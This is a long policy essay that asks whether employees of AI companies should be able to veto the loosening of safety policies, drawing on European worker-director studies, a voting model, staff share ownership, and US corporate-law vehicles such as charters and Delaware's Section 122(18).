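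Norwegian companies with worker directors paid more, but one study found that this was because they were larger and had more union members. Norwegian employees can demand a board seat once their company has 30 employees, so the study compared companies on either side of that threshold. The share of companies with a worker director jumped at 30 employees, but wages did not. The study also followed 789 companies that elected a worker director for the first time and found no significant change in pay afterwards.

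Comparisons of AI companies could mislead in the same way. If companies with staff representatives had stricter safety policies, the representatives might be the reason, or cautious executives might be more willing to give staff a say.

### Productivity and job security

The most favourable results come from Finland, where worker representatives had the least formal power. A 1991 law gave employees a right to representation in companies with at least 150 employees but let each company and its staff negotiate the form. Most companies that reached an agreement chose an advisory council or something similar. Without an agreement, employees could claim 20% of the seats on either the board or the management group, whichever the company chose. These representatives had no say in hiring or dismissing managers.

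In *Voice at Work*, Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2024) compared Finnish companies above and below the law's threshold, before and after it took effect. Representation raised output per worker by about 7%. It also reduced the rate at which workers left their jobs for unemployment or other non-work by about two percentage points, or 14%. Finland was in a recession at the time, so the effect on job losses might be smaller in normal years. Representatives said that their role was to improve communication and that they had no direct power over decisions, which suggests that better information produced the gains.

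VoxEU, a website where economists summarise their research, reports that workers took up the board seats in about 15% of eligible companies, negotiated another arrangement in 40%, and had no representation in the remaining 45%, mostly because their employer had opposed it. A 1992 survey had found much higher take-up, so interest may have faded. If an AI company's staff had to claim a right of consent before they could use it, executives might likewise talk them out of claiming it.

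The Finnish study also tested Hirschman's idea that people who can speak up are less likely to leave, and found no clear effect on voluntary moves to other jobs. An AI company that gave its staff a formal channel for objections might therefore still lose the researchers who were most worried.

French labour relations are much more hostile than Finnish or German ones, but the results were similar. *A Seat at the Table* (Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke, 2025) studied a 2015 law that extended worker directors to companies with at least 1,000 employees. Stricter rules on mass dismissals already applied at the same size, so the study looked at how outcomes changed after 2015. Fewer people left their jobs, and companies used fewer fixed-term contracts. Pay generally did not change, and the study found no damage to company performance.

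### A third of the seats or half

Older research is more divided. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021), a review of the evidence, cites a survey of 30 studies on German boards. Ten found that worker directors improved company performance, 11 found no effect and nine found that they made it worse. Most of these studies could not separate the effect of the directors from the effects of other differences between companies.

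The best-known negative result comes from Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid, who in 2004 compared German companies on either side of 2,000 employees, the threshold above which workers have half the board seats instead of a third. They found that the stock market valued companies above the threshold less.

That finding is compatible with the 1994 study, which compared a third of the seats with none. Worker directors with half the seats can block a proposal much more easily than those with a third. A company can also have a lower share price without producing less. If worker directors save jobs that shareholders would have cut, workers gain at the shareholders' expense. A later study by Kim, Maug and Schneider fits this explanation. It found that workers at companies where they held half the seats had more protection from layoffs and earned slightly less.

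In their 2021 review, Jäger and colleagues doubt that equal boards cost shareholders much. If they did, companies would try to stay just below the 2,000-employee threshold, and several studies have found no sign of this. But many German companies have avoided equal boards by choosing a different legal form instead of staying small, which weakens this evidence. In one survey of German executives, 71% opposed abolishing minority representation, but executives viewed equal boards less favorably.

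### Too little power, or too little disagreement

In *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, Jäger and Schoefer (2026) suggest three reasons why worker directors change so little. Shareholders can outvote them. Many European employers already consult their staff informally. And unions, industry-wide pay agreements and labour laws may already deal with the problems worker directors would otherwise tackle.

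The interviews and surveys in the 2021 review support the first reason. Fewer than 5% of Finnish board-level representatives thought they could influence strategic decisions, and Swedish managing directors described worker representatives as completely inactive when boards discussed strategy. Representatives in several countries complained that managers told them about strategic decisions only after making up their minds. In Denmark, though, 55% of representatives said they had reasonable or high influence overall.

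There is less evidence that worker directors have small effects because other institutions already do their job. In the 1994 study, Jäger and colleagues found that the effect on wages was no larger in industries where collective agreements covered fewer workers. The French results also make it harder to attribute the small effects to friendly labour relations.

If worker directors change little because shareholders outvote them, these studies provide very little evidence about how a veto would work. Worker directors who oppose loosening a safety policy can't stop the change if they lose the vote, but under a rule requiring staff consent, the same opposition would block it.

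But some of the interviews suggest that worker directors often go along with management because they believe that what is good for the company is good for its employees. Most votes on German supervisory boards are reportedly unanimous. This may be because worker directors don't bother to oppose proposals they cannot defeat, or because executives drop unpopular ideas before the meeting. It may also be because the two sides mostly agree, in which case a veto would make little difference.

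Studies of stronger rights do not show which explanation is right. Jan Svejnar found in 1981 that boards with equal worker and shareholder representation had raised wages in coal, iron and steel by about 6%, but he had only industry averages. The study by Kim, Maug and Schneider suggests the opposite. German works councils can block some decisions, and more recent studies link them to slightly higher pay. All this evidence concerns pay, which employees bargain over constantly. A veto over a safety policy might matter only once in several years, and a study of average wages or output would probably miss its effect.

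### Dangers to the workers themselves

Employees have a reason to use their influence against dangers at work, since they are the ones who get hurt. They may also be the first to notice a faulty machine. Swedish workplace representatives say health and safety is one of the subjects they deal with most. Of Swedish managing directors, 96% say these representatives have a large or very large influence over working conditions.

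It is harder to show that this influence makes people safer. Harju and colleagues found that representation in Finland had no effect on spells of sickness, with an estimate precise enough to rule out a large one. Another study, cited in the 2021 review, found more sick leave at German companies with works councils. Their employees may have been less healthy or felt safer staying at home when ill. Sick leave also includes flu and other illnesses unrelated to work. Records of injuries and deaths in a dangerous industry such as mining would be a better test of whether worker influence prevents accidents.

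Even clear proof that worker directors make workplaces safer would only partly apply to AI safety policies. A miner who insists on a stronger roof protects himself and the people beside him, while an AI researcher who votes to keep a safeguard against biological weapons mostly protects strangers. AI employees could also die in a catastrophe, and some fear this, but they would bear only a tiny part of the total harm.

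### Harm to people outside the company

The four national studies concentrate on pay, jobs and company performance. In their 2021 review, Jäger and colleagues say they consider only the economic consequences of codetermination. They also examined ten European reforms between 1960 and 2019 and found no significant effect on wages, productivity or economic growth, though the estimates were imprecise. These measures would not necessarily reveal that a company had polluted a river, avoided tax or misled a regulator. Evidence that worker directors leave profits unchanged therefore does not show whether they make misconduct more or less likely.

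Worker directors' stated aims give some reason for hope. Berthold Huber, a worker representative on the board of Siemens, said in 2004 that codetermination opposed short-term shareholder interests and focused on safeguarding the company through investment and innovation. A director with that outlook might well oppose releasing a model that could ruin the company. Finnish representatives, however, said they mainly aimed to avoid layoffs and keep employment stable. Someone with those priorities might accept a risk to the public if it protected jobs. Volkswagen's emissions fraud, for example, helped sell the cars its jobs depended on.

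More investment is usually good for a company and its workers, but at an AI company it could mean more chips and larger data centres. Staff directors who pushed for investment might therefore speed up the development that safety campaigners want to slow.

The Finnish findings on information are more encouraging. Employee representatives could tell the board directly about a failed safety test, which would help directors who, like OpenAI's in 2023, do not trust what the chief executive tells them. An advisory council might learn more than voting worker directors, because executives have less reason to hide plans from people who cannot block those plans.

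### How far this applies to AI researchers

The people in these studies are very different from the staff of a leading AI company. Most of the German corporations had fewer than 500 employees, far fewer than Anthropic. The German wage records are also capped at the maximum income subject to social security contributions, so they show little about how worker directors affect top earners' pay.

Share ownership matters even more. Jensen and Meckling expected workers to run down a company's capital because it belonged to someone else. AI researchers with large shareholdings would lose some of their own wealth by doing this, so they have less reason to do it. This makes the European results, which are reassuring for investors, more likely to hold at an AI company. But the same shares also give researchers a reason to approve a profitable release, which is less reassuring for the public.

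If formal rights add little where employers already listen to their staff, a board seat would help sales or support employees more than it would help famous scientists, at least until AI made the scientists easier to replace.

American conditions make prediction harder still. European unions often organise the elections for worker representatives and supply many of the candidates, while many American workplaces have no union to do either. Jäger and colleagues also note that the National Labor Relations Act, the main American law on unions, restricts cooperative staff bodies even when both managers and workers want one. Earlier American experiments with worker participation collapsed when managers lost interest and no union fought to keep them. An AI company that voluntarily gave its staff a say could withdraw it just as easily, unless the rule granting it also required staff to agree to its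 repeal.

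## Would a staff veto protect commitments or favour release?

The European studies cannot show how AI companies' employees would use a veto, because few of the worker directors they covered could block a decision. Whether a veto would protect a safety policy depends mainly on whether the typical employee's view is closer to the current rule or to the one management wants.

### One vote on one scale

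Suppose every possible safety policy has a score from 0 (no restrictions) to 10 (the strictest). The current policy scores 6, and management wants 3. Each employee has a preferred score and likes a policy less the further it is from that score in either direction. M is the preferred score of the median employee, who is in the middle when all staff are ranked from loosest to strictest. Management makes one take-it-or-leave-it proposal, and the policy stays at 6 unless a majority of employees accepts it.

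Employees vote for a proposal if it is at least as close to their preferred score as 6 is. If management proposes 4, everyone who prefers 5 or less votes yes, because 5 is halfway between 4 and 6, so the proposal passes if M is 5 or lower. Management chooses the passing proposal nearest to 3.

| Median employee's preferred score (M) | Scores a majority would accept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 to 8 | 6, no loosening |
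| 6 | 6 only | 6, no loosening |
| 5.5 | 5 to 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 to 6 | 4 |
| 4.5 | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 to 6 | 3 |

When M is between 4.5 and 6, management can move the policy to 2M − 6, twice as far as the median employee wants. If M is 5, that employee would like to loosen the rule by one point, but management can loosen it by two because the employee finds 4 as good as 6. Staff do badly here because only management writes the proposals. Even so, the veto fails completely only if the median employee is at least halfway to management's position, which here means 4.5 or lower.

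Management acting alone would get 3, whatever the staff thought. A pure veto cannot produce a looser result than that, even if employees are keener on releases than their executives. With M at 1, staff would vote for 1, but management would propose 3. The worry that employees with shares would vote for looser rules is therefore a reason to expect little protection from a veto, but it does not suggest that a veto would make loosening worse.

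The danger is that staff could block a stricter policy. Suppose an accident persuades management to tighten the policy from 6 to 8. If M is 5, staff would refuse, because 8 is three points from what the median employee wants and 6 is only one point away. If M is 6.5, staff would like a stricter policy but would accept at most 7. Management can get 8 only if M is 7 or higher.

These results hold for a single vote. Over several years, executives might avoid tightening a rule because staff might not let them fully loosen it again. If they wanted to try 8 for a year and then return to 6, staff with M at 7.5 would let them go back only as far as 7. Executives who foresaw this might leave the rule at 6, and the policy would be looser that year than if staff had no veto.

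### What staff could do besides refuse

The model assumes that employees care only about the policy, but management could pay them to accept a change, much as Volkswagen's employee representatives traded their consent for promises about plants. Staff at 7 who would refuse any loosening without payment might accept one for $1 million each. An AI company could afford that. thezvi reports that Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, and paying $1 million to each of its roughly 5,300 employees would cost about 4% of the total.

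A company that decides when its employees can sell their shares could make the offer without an open bribe, by announcing the next sale shortly after a difficult vote. *OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026) reports that OpenAI used its own money in August 2026 to buy back about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff, whereas outside investors had bought the shares in its two previous sales.

Management can weaken a veto by paying employees, but it would not pay for a policy looser than the one it wants. To get a looser policy, employees would need positive power, meaning the ability to make changes as well as block them. The right to choose directors could give them this. Suppose the executives are content with 6 and the median employee wants 4. If staff have only a veto, the policy stays at 6 because nobody proposes a change. If staff elected most of the board, they could choose directors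 who wanted 4 and would replace executives who disagreed. OpenAI's employees had no such right in 2023, but they changed the board anyway by threatening to leave.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) restricts Class E shares to votes on "certain limited matters", but the shares may give the company's employees a little power to pass measures as well as block them. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, says the plan would give staff tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues, which they could use to settle a tie either way. If employees joined the founders in overruling the Long-Term Benefit Trust, they could help to remove an obstacle to loosening safety policies, whereas with only a veto they could do no more to help than decline to use it.

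Employees can also press for a release informally, with or without a veto. An engineer who has waited months to ship a model can threaten to join a rival as credibly as a safety researcher can. A broad veto could give such employees something to bargain with. If executives urgently needed to amend the policy to comply with a new law, staff who wanted looser rules could withhold consent until the amendment also relaxed other parts of the policy.

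### What employees own

Employees of the leading AI companies stand to gain a lot of money if their companies succeed. In October 2025 more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, an average of about $11 million each, according to Mint's *OpenAI staff cashed out 6.6 billion dollars in one day, says report*. About 75 of them each sold the maximum of $30 million, together about a third of the total, and the others averaged roughly $8 million. OpenAI had required staff to wait two years before selling, so this was the first chance to sell for many who joined after the launch of ChatGPT.

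Anthropic's share sales started smaller and grew quickly. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported that in 2025 the company offered to buy up to 20% of the shares of anyone with at least two years' service, capped at $2 million per person. The price valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. By February 2026 it was arranging a sale at a valuation of about $350 billion, open to people with only 12 months' service, and had lined up buyers for $5 billion to $6 billion of shares, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion*.

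Holders sold about $4.66 billion of shares in a sale that closed in April. If this was the sale that Anthropic had been arranging in February, employees sold several hundred million dollars less than the buyers were ready to buy. Limits on how much each person could sell may explain the shortfall, but staff may also have expected the price to rise. That expectation would have been right, since the buyers paid about $26 a share and an updated version of Anthropic's prospectus assumed a listing price of $74, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

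The original October filing valued all outstanding stock options at $98.2 billion at the end of June, after subtracting what holders must pay for the shares. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that holders could already exercise options worth $50.1 billion of that total. The full amount averages $18.5 million for each of 5,300 employees, but the average is misleading. The average exercise price was only $2.89, which suggests that most of the options date from when the company was much smaller and that early employees hold a large part of them. Former staff may hold some too.

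Newer employees also have a financial stake. Anthropic expects to record another $23.7 billion in expenses for restricted stock units, which are shares that employees receive after meeting conditions such as a period of service. That is about $4.5 million per employee, and people who resign early would normally lose any shares they have not yet earned.

If refusing an amendment delayed a release and lowered the share price by 5%, an employee with $18.5 million in options would lose about $900,000. One vote among 5,300 almost never decides the result, so voting on principle usually costs an employee nothing. But colleagues who discuss the vote beforehand will all know what a refusal could cost them, and money can affect which arguments they find convincing.

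The timing of a vote also matters. Under the listing terms that IBTimes UK describes, certain employees could sell up to 10% of their covered shares from the first day of trading and another 35% after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results. If they voted on a profitable release this winter, most of their wealth would still depend on the share price.

Owning shares can also make employees cautious. An investor with a little of everything can absorb the failure of one company, but an employee with nearly all their savings in Anthropic cannot, and so has a strong financial reason to oppose a release that might bring lawsuits or a government ban. Shares give staff little financial reason to worry about the worst risks, because no other investment would protect their wealth if the company killed everyone. thezvi remarks that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically in that case.

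Wealthy people do not always want more money. An OpenAI employee who has already made $11 million is rich enough to vote against a profitable release, or to resign. Some staff put their remaining shares into charitable funds after the October sale. Pledging shares to charity removes much of the personal motive for wanting a high share price, but someone who has pledged shares to fight malaria will still want them to be worth as much as possible. This matters for Class E stock because most of its votes go to employees who have made such pledges.

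### Donations and signatures

Political donations are better evidence of what employees want than their shareholdings, because donors give up money for a cause they chose. Anthropic employees had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026, according to an analysis of federal records in Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. The largest recipients were Alex Bores, the main author of New York's AI safety law, and Scott Wiener, who led the effort to pass California's. OpenAI employees had given more than $300,000, and many of the largest donors seemed to work on AI safety. Google and SpaceX staff gave millions in the 2024 election, but to candidates less closely identified with regulating their own industry.

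These totals come from very few people. Anthropic's donors gave more than $12,500 each on average, so there were about 70 of them, and the three largest gave about a third of the money. Federal records normally leave out people who give less than $200, so some smaller donors will be missing.

Donations in the next quarter were even more concentrated. The Western Journal's *OpenAI Employees Dropped More Than $296K on Democrats While Republicans Got Nothing*, a conservative outlet's article based on the same federal records, put Anthropic employees' giving at about $1.6 million. One researcher gave $500,000 of that, or 31%, to a group supporting Bores. At OpenAI, a single $200,000 gift to the same group made up about two thirds of employees' donations there.

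OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted Bores to lose, but the company's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him, according to Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*. These employees were clearly willing to oppose an executive. Anthropic's donors mostly backed the same side as their executives, so their gifts do not show how they would vote if management wanted to loosen a safety policy.

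An employee can also support a law that binds every company and still oppose a strict rule that binds only their own. Such an employee might give Bores the legal maximum and then vote to loosen Anthropic's policy because OpenAI had loosened its own. Donations are some evidence of which laws employees want, but M measures the rule they would accept at their own company, whatever its competitors do.

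Letters involve more people, but July's "Pacing the Frontier" letter is still of little help in predicting a staff vote. Estimates of the share of AI company staff who signed it range from about 4% to 10%. If 8% signed and all of them would vote against loosening a safety policy, opponents would still need about 46% of the remaining staff to reach half the workforce, compared with 50% of all staff if nobody's vote were known.

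The signatories are also not a representative sample of their colleagues. People sign if they hear about a letter, feel strongly about it and think they can bear the risk, and all three vary across a company. Famous researchers were much more likely than others to sign in July, and some staff at Google DeepMind did not know about the letter on military work. Signatures can also understate support, because employees who agree with a letter may not sign for fear of hurting their careers.

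The same number of signatures can therefore come from a workforce that would approve a loosening of the safety policy or from one that would reject it. In a company of 1,000 people, 60 signatures could mean that 400 employees oppose the change and 15% of them signed, or that 700 oppose it and fewer than 9% signed.

An anonymous survey of the whole workforce would be better evidence if it asked about a particular amendment and stated what the company expected to gain from it. A general question about whether AI is dangerous would be less useful, because an employee can think it is and still want their own company to build it first.

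### Where the median employee probably stands

The median employee may want different things on different subjects. On military work, the evidence suggests that employees are fairly strict. Nolan reports that OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon led to dissent among its staff, at least one senior resignation and customer boycotts. Sam Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Curi reports that after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, researchers also complicated the company's attempts to reach an agreement. These objections cost employees little financially, because the contracts were small compared with the companies' other business.

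People who want caution would find it harder to win a vote on releasing a profitable model. Many more employees would have worked on it, and its release would make everyone's shares more valuable. Those in favour of release could also argue that a rival was about to release something similar with weaker safeguards. The people who donate and sign letters come disproportionately from research, while a ballot would include sales, recruitment and finance. But many staff chose these companies partly because of their stated missions, and an employee who wanted only money could have worked somewhere less controversial.

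On commercial releases, the most likely position for M at a company like Anthropic is somewhat below the existing rule, perhaps between 4.5 and 6 in the model. This is a guess, and the evidence does not rule out 4 or 7. If it is right, a staff veto would force executives who wanted to abolish a safeguard to settle for weakening it moderately, though probably still more than most employees wanted.

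M would also change with events. An incident like the July attack on Hugging Face might raise it for a few months, and a rival's successful launch could lower it again. Executives who control the timing of a proposal could wait for a favourable moment.

### Resignations, hiring and the share listing

M also changes when people leave. Suppose a company has 100 employees, of whom 55 oppose a loosening and 45 support it. The change would fail in a ballot. But if 11 opponents resign in protest before the vote, it passes by 45 votes to 44, even though nobody has changed their mind.

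Each resignation may still have made executives more nervous, and Wiblin wants more employees to object loudly and sometimes quit. That is reasonable advice for employees who have only informal power. Under a staff-consent rule, opponents who resign would also lose their vote, so it would make sense for them to stay until after the ballot.

Hiring can undo the effect of resignations or make it worse. If the company replaces all 12 people, at least seven of the newcomers must oppose the change to stop it, because a 50–50 tie keeps the old rule. Seven out of 12 is close to the original 55%. But people who accept a job just after a well-publicised protest are probably less troubled by the company's policy than those who left.

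Growth matters more than replacement at a company that is expanding quickly. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by September 2026. Even if everyone from 2024 had stayed, they would make up less than 18% of the electorate. A company that wanted to loosen its policy could wait while it hired, without choosing new staff for their opinions. New employees may care as much about safety as old ones, but the people who were there when the company made a promise would soon be a small minority of those deciding whether to keep it.

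In the model, management can also get a looser rule by waiting. With M at 5.5, management can move the policy from 6 to 5 now. If M later falls to 4.5, a second proposal can move it from 5 to 4. If management instead waits until M falls and makes only one proposal, it can move the policy from 6 to 3.

Objectors who leave one AI company often join another. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* notes that all seven of Anthropic's founders used to work at OpenAI, and Jan Leike joined Anthropic after resigning from OpenAI in 2024. Such moves would lower M at the company the objectors leave and raise it at the one they join. A staff veto would then be strongest at the company with the most cautious workforce and weakest where it was most needed. If the cautious company feels it must match the careless one, its employees may eventually approve looser safety policies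 too.

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 will probably speed up departures. Employees of an unlisted company usually have to wait for it to arrange a share sale, and they can miss the sale if they leave early. Once the selling restrictions that follow a listing end, people with large vested holdings can sell whenever they like and no longer need the job. Early employees have the most to sell. If they are also more committed to the original mission than later recruits, the listing will remove some of the staff most likely to oppose loosening the safety policies.

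It will also affect those who stay. Employees will see within minutes how investors react to a delayed release, because the share price will show it. Those who have sold most of their shares will have less reason to care. New recruits receive shares at a much higher price than earlier employees did, so they have made smaller gains and would feel a fall more. Nobody knows yet which effect will be largest, but a vote held before early employees can sell freely could have a very different result from one held two years later.

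### If AI does the research

Researchers have informal leverage because their companies cannot easily replace them. Anthropic's figures suggest that this could change quickly. Claude, its family of AI models, wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to Mint's article on Anthropic's prospectus. In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. However, a prospectus is meant to attract investors, and writing code is only part of research. Someone still has to decide which experiments to run and judge whether the results make sense.

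So far, automation has not reduced the number of people Anthropic needs. Its workforce grew more than fivefold while Claude took over most of the coding. Revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, but that does not by itself make anyone hard to replace. If a new recruit could direct the same AI systems just as well, the company would lose little when an employee left.

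For a while, automation could increase the leverage of a few people. If 20 researchers direct work that once needed 500, those 20 can stop it, and they can organise more easily than 500 could. Their leverage would disappear if AI learned to direct the work too. A strike would also be less disruptive, since AI systems could continue training and testing models without the researchers. The DeepMind researcher whom Nolan interviewed thought that automation had already made protest harder by reducing headcounts across the industry. Anthropic's growth shows that headcounts have not yet fallen everywhere.

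Employees with a formal vote would keep it even if the company came to need them less, as long as they still had jobs. A legal right to refuse would so outlast informal leverage, and it would be most valuable after executives had stopped worrying about resignations.

But companies can shrink the electorate by automating jobs. Suppose the company with 100 employees automates 60 jobs, 40 of them held by opponents of the loosening. A vote that would have failed by 55 to 45 now passes by 25 to 15. This could happen even if executives dismissed nobody for their views, for example if the company automates safety testing before it automates sales for ordinary business reasons. In the extreme case, a few dozen people whom management had chosen to keep would hold the veto.

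The remaining voters might also know less. Engineers who write code themselves may notice when a colleague removes a safeguard, but someone supervising many AI systems could miss it. Employees would then have to rely more on what executives told them about the change they were voting on.

Staff could also lose the vote itself. If a board could repeal it, researchers could deter the board by threatening to leave, but only while they were hard to replace. Once AI does their work, only a law, or a rule that the company cannot change without their consent, would protect the vote. Anthropic's existing employee votes lack this protection, because the Class E shares expire with the founders' special share. Researchers who want a formal say would therefore be wise to demand it while their companies still depend on them.

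## How a staff-consent rule could be written

Few of the people who want employees of AI companies to have more power have asked for a staff vote on safety policy. Their published proposals would give staff advice, information or a voice on the board, but none would clearly require staff to agree before a company loosened its safety rules. The designs below therefore had to be built from existing company and labour law, and nobody has published them as proposals.

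### What people have proposed

*Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings commentary by a venture capitalist, comes closest to proposing a board seat for employees. The author imagines employees lobbying for a representative on the board, and suggests that a debate about firing a chief executive might then go differently. The commentary also suggests bodies like works councils, which would advise executives. The author argues that employees are closest to the technology, have less ego at stake in changing their minds, and have less incentive to maximise the share price. The last claim is harder to believe of employees with millions of dollars in stock options.

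Amazon staff have asked for more direct power, though mainly over AI used inside the company, not the models it sells. In an open letter from Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, 1,235 employees demanded working groups of non-managers with "significant ownership" over how or whether their parts of the company use AI. They wrote that people who develop, train and use AI have a responsibility to intervene. The letter does not define "ownership", which could mean a veto.

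The Center for Labor and Just Economy's *Worker Power and Voice in the AI Response* (2024) proposes that workers elect an "AI impact monitor" wherever an employer uses AI to watch or manage them. The monitor, who could be an outsider with technical training, could demand explanations from a human manager and report complaints to regulators, but could not block anything.

Others would rely on organising. In *The Tech Workers Building A.I. Are Scared of It, Too* (2026), the Columbia law professor Kate Andrias argues that workers must have a say in what they build because they can see risks before regulators do. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a staff group could call itself the "OpenAI Research Council" and use the threat of a strike to press demands, such as that the company admit outside evaluators by a fixed date.

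### Which changes would need consent

If every amendment needed consent, staff could block stricter policies, so it makes sense to require consent only for loosening. The rule would then also have to cover other ways executives could loosen the policy, such as waiving a requirement once, redefining a danger threshold, switching to an easier test or letting a dated commitment lapse. Covering all of these would mean more ballots, some on technical details that few voters understand.

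Executives could also bundle a loosening with attractive reforms. A separate vote on each loosening would prevent this, but it would also block some reasonable bargains. Staff might accept a weaker promise in one area only in return for outside inspections, and with separate votes neither side could be sure that the other half of the deal would pass.

Someone must also decide whether a change loosens the policy. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. In April 2025 it revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Even so, safety experts disagreed about the revision, and some praised improvements in it, according to Fortune (2025).

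Those experts were judging the whole document. It would be easier to test only whether the new text lets the company do anything that the old text forbade or made conditional. OpenAI's revision would count as a loosening under this test, however good the rest of it was. So would replacing an outdated safeguard with a better one, because the company could then stop using the old safeguard. Staff would probably approve such a change, but the company would have to hold a ballot first.

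The board should not apply the test alone, since it would be judging its own proposal. Staff, however, would be tempted to call every change a loosening. An outside arbiter chosen by both sides would be fairer, but would need to rule within days. A lawsuit over the question could take months.

### Who would vote

A ballot of all staff would be hard for management to manipulate, but many voters would know little about the risks. Restricting the vote to technical staff would mean better-informed voters, but would leave the decision to people who may have spent months building the model in question. It would also create arguments about who counts as technical.

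Safety staff are the most obvious specialists to hold a veto, but executives decide who belongs to a safety team. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team after ten months. If that team had held the veto, the company could have removed the veto by reorganising.

Elected delegates could study confidential evidence and meet at short notice. But executives would find it easier to win over 15 people than 5,000, and delegates who work closely with management may start to think like managers, as critics say happened at Volkswagen. As a compromise, delegates could examine the evidence and all staff could vote.

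The rule should also determine who can vote as of a particular date, such as the day the board publishes its proposal. Otherwise a company could change the electorate by rushing through hiring or dismissals before the ballot. A fixed date would not prevent slower changes to the electorate from growth and automation.

### How to count the votes

Suppose a company has 5,300 employees and 60% of them vote. A majority of the votes cast would be 1,591, but a majority of all employees would be 2,651, or 83% of those voting. If the rule required a majority of all employees, not voting would have the same effect as voting no.

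A minimum turnout creates a different problem, because opponents can block a change by not voting. In a company of 1,000 people where at least half must vote, a change passes if 400 vote yes and 200 vote no. If the 200 opponents stay at home, turnout falls to 400 and the change fails. A minimum number of yes votes, say a third of all staff, would be better because opponents would gain nothing by staying away.

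Requiring two thirds of the votes would protect the existing policy more strongly. The deciding voter would be someone stricter than about two thirds of their colleagues, rather than the median employee. But a third of the voters could then hold up a sensible change, perhaps to win concessions on something else.

The ballot should be secret, given the reports of peer pressure over OpenAI's 2023 letter. An outside firm should run it, because a company that ran the vote on its own computer systems could discover how people voted. If employees vote through delegates, secrecy would protect the delegates from executives, but it would also hide their votes from the colleagues they represent, who need to know how they voted.

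### What voters could see

To judge a change, staff would need to know not only its wording but also what tests had found, what executives expected to gain and what could go wrong. The Center for Labor and a Just Economy recommends giving monitors information they can understand, or access to independent experts who can explain it. Staff voting on a safety policy would need the same.

Wider access makes leaks more likely. Suppose each person who sees a document has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking it, independently of everyone else. The chance of at least one leak is about 1.5% with 15 delegates, 18% with 200 readers and more than 99% with 5,300. The true odds are unknown, but employees already leak what is said in staff meetings. In September 2026 Sam Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and two people who attended described his remarks to reporters,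 according to The Irish Times.

The company could publish the proposed wording, give the unredacted evidence only to delegates, and have the delegates write a report for voters. Publishing the wording would let rivals see the company's plans before the vote. At a listed company, the evidence might affect the share price, so delegates might have to stop trading the company's shares until the evidence became public.

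Employees must also be free to argue about the proposal. OpenAI (2026) published a Raising Concerns Policy in January that protects employees' right to raise issues about AI safety and company policies. A consent rule would have to extend that protection to campaigning against a proposal, including by employees who have seen confidential evidence, and specify what they may repeat.

### Emergencies

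A company could always tighten its safety policy without waiting for a ballot, so the rule would cause no difficulty in most emergencies. Occasionally, though, a company might need to loosen its policy quickly. For instance, hackers might be exploiting a flaw in hospital software while the policy barred the company from giving the hospital's engineers a restricted model that could find the fix.

The rule could let the board briefly suspend a safeguard in an emergency without a staff vote. Executives would then be tempted to describe commercial problems as emergencies, and even a brief suspension can have permanent effects if the company releases a dangerous model during it. The rule should therefore limit how often the board can use this power and ban public releases during a suspension.

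### Legal vehicles in the United States

A company could include a staff vote in its safety policy, but the board could repeal it as easily as any other part. American law offers several stronger ways to establish a right to vote. The first three in the table depend on company law, which for OpenAI and Anthropic means Delaware law, since both were incorporated there.

| Vehicle | Who would hold the right | How the company could remove it |
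|---|---|---|
| Charter provision | Employees, as the charter defines them | Board proposal and shareholder vote |
| Special share | A trust acting for employees | Only with the trust's consent, if the drafting is good |
| Contract under section 122(18) | Shareholders who sign it, or a body it names | Agreement between the parties, or a conflicting charter provision |
| Union agreement | A union | Renegotiation, or expiry after a few years |

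In Delaware, a company's charter (its founding document) can limit the board's powers. It can also make a provision depend on an outside event, including a decision by another person or body, so it could probably make changes to the safety policy depend on a staff ballot. But shareholders, not employees, vote on charter amendments. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so they and the board could normally repeal the provision together. Employees who owned no shares might also struggle to enforce it in court.

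A staff-consent rule could be attached to a special share. The company would issue the share to an employee trust, and the charter would require that share's consent for certain changes to the safety policy. The trustees would have to vote as the staff ballot instructed. Delaware law gives a class of shares its own vote on charter amendments that would harm its rights, so the company could not amend the charter to remove the share's rights without the trust's consent. The drafters would also need to cover mergers, because a company can sometimes use a merger to eliminate a class of shares. Anthropic already has a share of this general kind, through which its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors. The main drawback is that existing shareholders would have to agree to create the new share.

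In February 2024 a Delaware court held that the investment bank Moelis could not give its founder a contractual veto over much of the board's work. Later that year legislators added Section 122(18) to Delaware's General Corporation Law. It lets a company sign a contract with current or prospective shareholders that requires the consent of "one or more persons or bodies" before the company takes specified actions. An employee trust that owned shares could sign such a contract, and the board could approve it without a shareholder vote.

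However, the contract could not override the charter, and the directors would still have their usual legal duties. The trust would also need the right to seek a court order blocking a forbidden change, because money would be a poor remedy for a dangerous release.

DeepMind's history shows what can happen to a contractual promise that nobody enforces. Obsolete reports that when Google bought the company in 2014, it agreed to clauses that barred military use of DeepMind's technology and placed any future AGI under an independent ethics board. The board met in 2015 and never met again. By 2017, the people with the most reason to enforce the promise worked for Google. DeepMind's founders tried to break away that year, but they stayed after Google raised their pay and their staff's.

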